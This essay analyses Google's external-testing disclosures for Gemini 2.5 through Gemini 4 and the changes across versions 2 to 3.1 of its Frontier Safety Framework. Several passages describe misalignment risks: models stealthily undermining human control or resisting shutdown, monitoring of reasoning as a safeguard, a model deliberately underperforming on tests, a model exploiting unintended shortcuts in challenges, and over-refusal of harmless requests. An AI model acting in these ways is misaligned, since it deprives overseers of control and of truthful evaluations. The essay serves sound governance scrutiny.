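By June Google had explained in its technical report which risks the outside groups examined, what access they had, that they chose their own methods and that Google paid them. Commitment VIII covers how outsiders take part and does not require Google to name them, so the letter's third demand goes beyond what Google signed. Google could also argue that the commitment concerns its general process, which it had already outlined in its report on Gemini 1.5.

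Commitment VIII lists governments first among outside actors, but Google's description of the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 doesn't mention them. Reporters asked about the UK institute in April and got no answer. Google confirmed the institute's role only in August, in a statement to the press about the letter. For five months, Google failed to explain whether and how a government body was involved in assessing its leading model. This is the clearest breach, and Google has only partly repaired it, because it has not said what the institute tested or when.

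Google also made a general promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities. It reported them late, but the text set no deadline, so Google did not break the promise as worded.

### What Google did with later models

Google had begun to publish faster before the letter appeared. It released the subscribers' version of Deep Think and a detailed model card on 1 August 2025. However, Google DeepMind gave only interim results from unnamed outside testers on weapons and cyberattacks, and wrote that safety testing for deceptive behaviour was still under way.

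Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. Outside groups had tested a similar earlier version, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says their findings informed Google's judgement of the model's risks. At least some outside results therefore came before the decision to release, which was an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report also says that Google assesses risks for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. That is closer to the signatories' view of deployment than Doshi's explanation was, but it does not settle whether an experimental release counts.

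The report still identified the safety testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". It named Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial of how much AI models help novices, but that trial used an older Gemini model. Mowshowitz credited Google with publishing safety results with the release this time, but was disappointed that the outside testers were anonymous. Three weeks later, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Google's models, including Gemini 3. They also announced a new research agreement under which Google would share models and data with the institute. They did not say when the institute had received Gemini 3, though the letter had asked for that kind of detail.

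Google does not appear to have answered the letter itself. PauseAI UK's page for it still recorded no reply in June 2026.

The Gemini 4 models have made it harder to say what counts as deployment. Google unveiled the first, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It published the model card on 13 October, together with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has separate sections on independent testing and on work with other third parties.

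*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model on 28 October. This model also went first to cyber defenders, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Neither of these limited releases was a deployment under the definition the parliamentarians proposed, because the public could not use the models. That definition would have covered the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lets a company give a more powerful model to selected customers before publishing any safety results.

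On 23 November 2026 Google DeepMind's page listed no card for Carbon or for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released five days earlier. The page may have been out of date, but Google had posted the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its release.

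## The third Frontier Safety Framework: stricter or looser?

When Google DeepMind launched the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it said the risks covered were beyond the capabilities of existing models (Google DeepMind, 2024). By August 2025, Google could not rule out that one of its models had reached a danger level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The exact wording of the rules had begun to affect real releases by the time version 3 came out on 22 September. Version 3 covers more risks and more kinds of use than version 2, but defines several danger levels less precisely and gives Google more freedom to decide that a risk is acceptable.

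### How version 3 works

The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Two of the levels refer to uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone compared with a person who has no generative AI.

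Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) also recommends a security level for each, which describes how well a company should protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection.

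| Area | A model reaches the level if it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 |
| Cyber attack | gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2 |
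| Accelerating AI research | has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Automating AI research | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google recommends only security level 2 for models that could help with weapons, partly because the people they would help most are unlikely to be able to steal them. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly use one to build something far more capable.

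A new model then goes through these steps:

1. Google runs early-warning tests on each new frontier model, and repeats them if a later version is materially more capable. It gives the model extra software and other aids, to avoid underestimating what people could do with it.
2. Google compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets low enough to warn that the model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment.
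3. If the model crosses the threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan. For a model that is still far away, the plan may only involve more testing.
4. If the model has reached a level, Google develops safeguards, tries to break them, and writes a safety case arguing that they reduce the risk enough.
5. An internal body reviews the safety case, and Google releases the model only if that body accepts it. Google can revise the case later if monitoring turns up new problems.

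Google can judge the two AI research levels partly by how much its models speed up its own work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does, whereas criminals might try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

### What changed from version 2

Google DeepMind (2025) had published version 2 in February, and version 3 added the manipulation level. Google first reported results for that level in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. For the test, it recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured how far their opinions had moved and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures,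 but not clearly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and its results were not close to the alert threshold.

Version 3 also requires safety cases in more situations. Version 2 required an approved safety case only before a model became generally available. Version 3 requires one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a level, which would seem to include "experimental" releases. For the AI research levels, it also requires one before large-scale use inside Google. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that such models may act in ways nobody directed, and that Google would probably build them into its own AI development. These stricter requirements partly address Zach Stein-Perlman's point that much of the danger comes from models companies use internally.

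Press coverage focused instead on the risk that a model might resist human control, which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown* (2025) both stressed. Google's announcement encouraged the view that this was a change, but version 2 already included the two levels for this kind of misalignment, with the same definitions. They describe a model that is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Version 3 calls the levels "illustrative" and attaches no security level or test of acceptable risk to them. It also drops a passage about how developers should build safety cases for this risk. Both versions suggest software that monitors a model's written reasoning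 as one safeguard.

Other changes made the rules looser or vaguer. Version 2's cyber uplift level applied to models that could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Its level for accelerating AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3 drops both numbers. It also drops a separate cyber autonomy level, which covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Help with such attacks now counts only if they are high-impact and the extra expected harm is severe.

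The level for automating AI research may have become stricter. Version 2 described a model that could automate the whole process of AI research, whereas version 3 refers to automating the work of "any team" at Google. A model would reach the new level sooner if "any team" means a single team, but little has changed if it means every team.

Version 2 also said that Google might pause a model's release or further development until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3 still blocks release until the safety case is good enough, but it no longer mentions pausing development, even though the Seoul commitments include a promise not to develop a model at all in extreme cases. Version 2 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, but Version 3 refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who approves the plans.

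### Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and the weapons alert

Google assessed one model before the change and another after it. It tested the subscribers' version of Deep Think under version 2 of the framework. Under that version, a model reached the weapons level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker, with "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Eight Google experts and seven outside ones worked through attack scenarios with the model before Google added its new safeguards. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack, but its answers did not consistently get an attacker past all the steps where attackers are most likely to fail.

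Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but the company needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the full level. It released the model with extra safeguards, including measures to block dangerous answers, automated monitoring of usage with human review of suspicious cases, and the power to disable accounts. The weights already had level 2 protection. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. The framework worked as intended here, since Google took precautions even though the result was uncertain. By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the full level.

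Version 3 had meanwhile changed the definition of the weapons level. A model now reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". This covers better-resourced attackers than before, but expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. Google therefore has to consider whether a model would lead to more harm in practice, not only what it could help someone do.

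Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the weapons alert under this definition, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about planning DNA cloning experiments and about equally well at troubleshooting virology procedures. Google's experts found that its answers about biological, chemical and radiological weapons mostly saved time and lacked the detail an attacker would need. Its answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already on the web.

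Google describes the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The rewording may have prevented an alert that the old definition would have triggered. But Google had also changed its methods and considered early results from the Panoplia Laboratories trial. It has not published a weapons result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition or for Deep Think under the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between the two models' results came from the wording. Google kept safeguards against weapons misuse on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change had limited practical effect on that release.

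The cyber alert went off under both versions. Google tests hacking skills with a set of challenges, and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because in its November report Google credits the Gemini 2.5 models with solving 6 of the 12. Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of its 11 successes, though Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both the intended way.

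Google nevertheless concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the full cyber level, because it solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. The older challenges each test one step, such as exploiting a known flaw in a program. The newer ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model has to explore a network and break in more than once. A real attacker has to link the steps together, so it is sensible to distinguish the alert from the full level on this basis. But the newer results were preliminary, and Google's experts judge the evidence as a whole to decide whether a model has reached the level.

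### Is the extra discretion justified?

Flynn and colleagues defend version 3 by arguing that Google should address risks in proportion to their severity and save its most rigorous procedures for the most serious threats. A threshold based only on knowledge does this badly, because a model may answer hard questions about viruses and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory skills. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work, and Deep Think already refused some harmless requests. Google says it applies ordinary safety measures to all its models, long before they reach a Critical Capability Level.

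Proportion is a good principle, but expected harm is much harder to check than ability. Google calls its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is little historical evidence. Under version 2, an outside expert could at least ask whether a model made an attack ten times cheaper. Version 3 gives no figure for what counts as severe, so critics have no clear standard to hold Google to.

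The rules for accepting a risk are also loose if read literally. Google DeepMind will accept a model that has reached a level "if, for example", its safeguards have made the risk acceptable and its weights are secure enough. These conditions are only examples, so the company could accept a model on other grounds without breaking this rule. The requirement for an approved safety case before release limits that discretion, but the company writes the case, reviews it and decides what is acceptable.

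Google can also count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of releasing its own model, reasoning that the release adds little risk if an equally dangerous model is already available with less protection. This may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Version 2 let Google compare its model with others when choosing a security level, and gave the example of models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3 drops that qualification and also applies the comparison to safeguards against misuse.

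The security levels in the table are only recommendations, as they were in version 2. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) described them as the minimum that the whole field should apply. Google can settle for less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models elsewhere. It argues that one company's precautions achieve little if others don't take them too. That is a fair argument for common rules, but Google still has not firmly promised to meet the levels it recommends.

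A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, raised a broader objection in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review of the next version. The researcher criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google may involve outside experts, but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The researcher contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The criticism applies equally to version 3.0, under which Google "may" consult outsiders, including governments, where appropriate. It is the most serious of these objections, because outside review would make the vague thresholds and flexible criteria much less worrying.

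### The influence of the EU code

Some of the new text probably came from European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, has a chapter on safety and security. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, published a sample safety framework in August 2025 that draws mainly on that chapter. Both that sample and version 3 divide risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Version 3 also contains terms such as "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring", which are common in European regulation and do not appear in the main text of version 2.

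The code seems to have influenced the framework's procedures more than its danger levels. Version 3 explains more fully when Google will reassess a model and commits Google to updating the framework at least once a year. The framework does not mention the code, so the code's influence is an inference from the wording. The GovAI researcher likewise thinks the framework helps show how Google meets some of its legal obligations, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, while Google does not appear to have done so.

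### Version 3.1 and Gemini 4

Google revised the framework on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, so a model can now trigger safeguards and a review before it reaches the Critical Capability Level. This partly answers the worry that version 3.0 had raised the threshold for weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. Its definition nearly matches that of the lower misalignment level Google had called illustrative, but a model that reaches it must now undergo regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google.

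Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels to "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The new version removes the words "for example" before the conditions for accepting a risk. But Google can still take a rival's weaker safeguards into account when deciding whether to accept a risk, and can still decide that less security is enough.

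Some of the smaller changes loosen the rules. Google now promises to review the framework every year, whereas version 3.0 promised to update it. It can skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if an internal body agrees. A new section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the people or bodies responsible. The GovAI researcher called this section thin because it leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also found the stealth level vague and the line between "significant" and "severe" weapons risks unclear, but judged the update a meaningful improvement overall. That seems right, since version 3.1 fixes some of version 3.0's worst gaps, although it gives outsiders no more control.

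Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described the same tracked levels and higher security. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google applies both kinds of capability level. For weapons, Google also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which would undermine any early-warning system.

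Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research with humans still involved, and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Version 2's example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace would have been hard to measure, but it gave outsiders a rough idea of how much acceleration Google would consider dangerous. Its removal matters most here, because the current wording lets Google decide what counts as substantial while its models are already doing some of the research.
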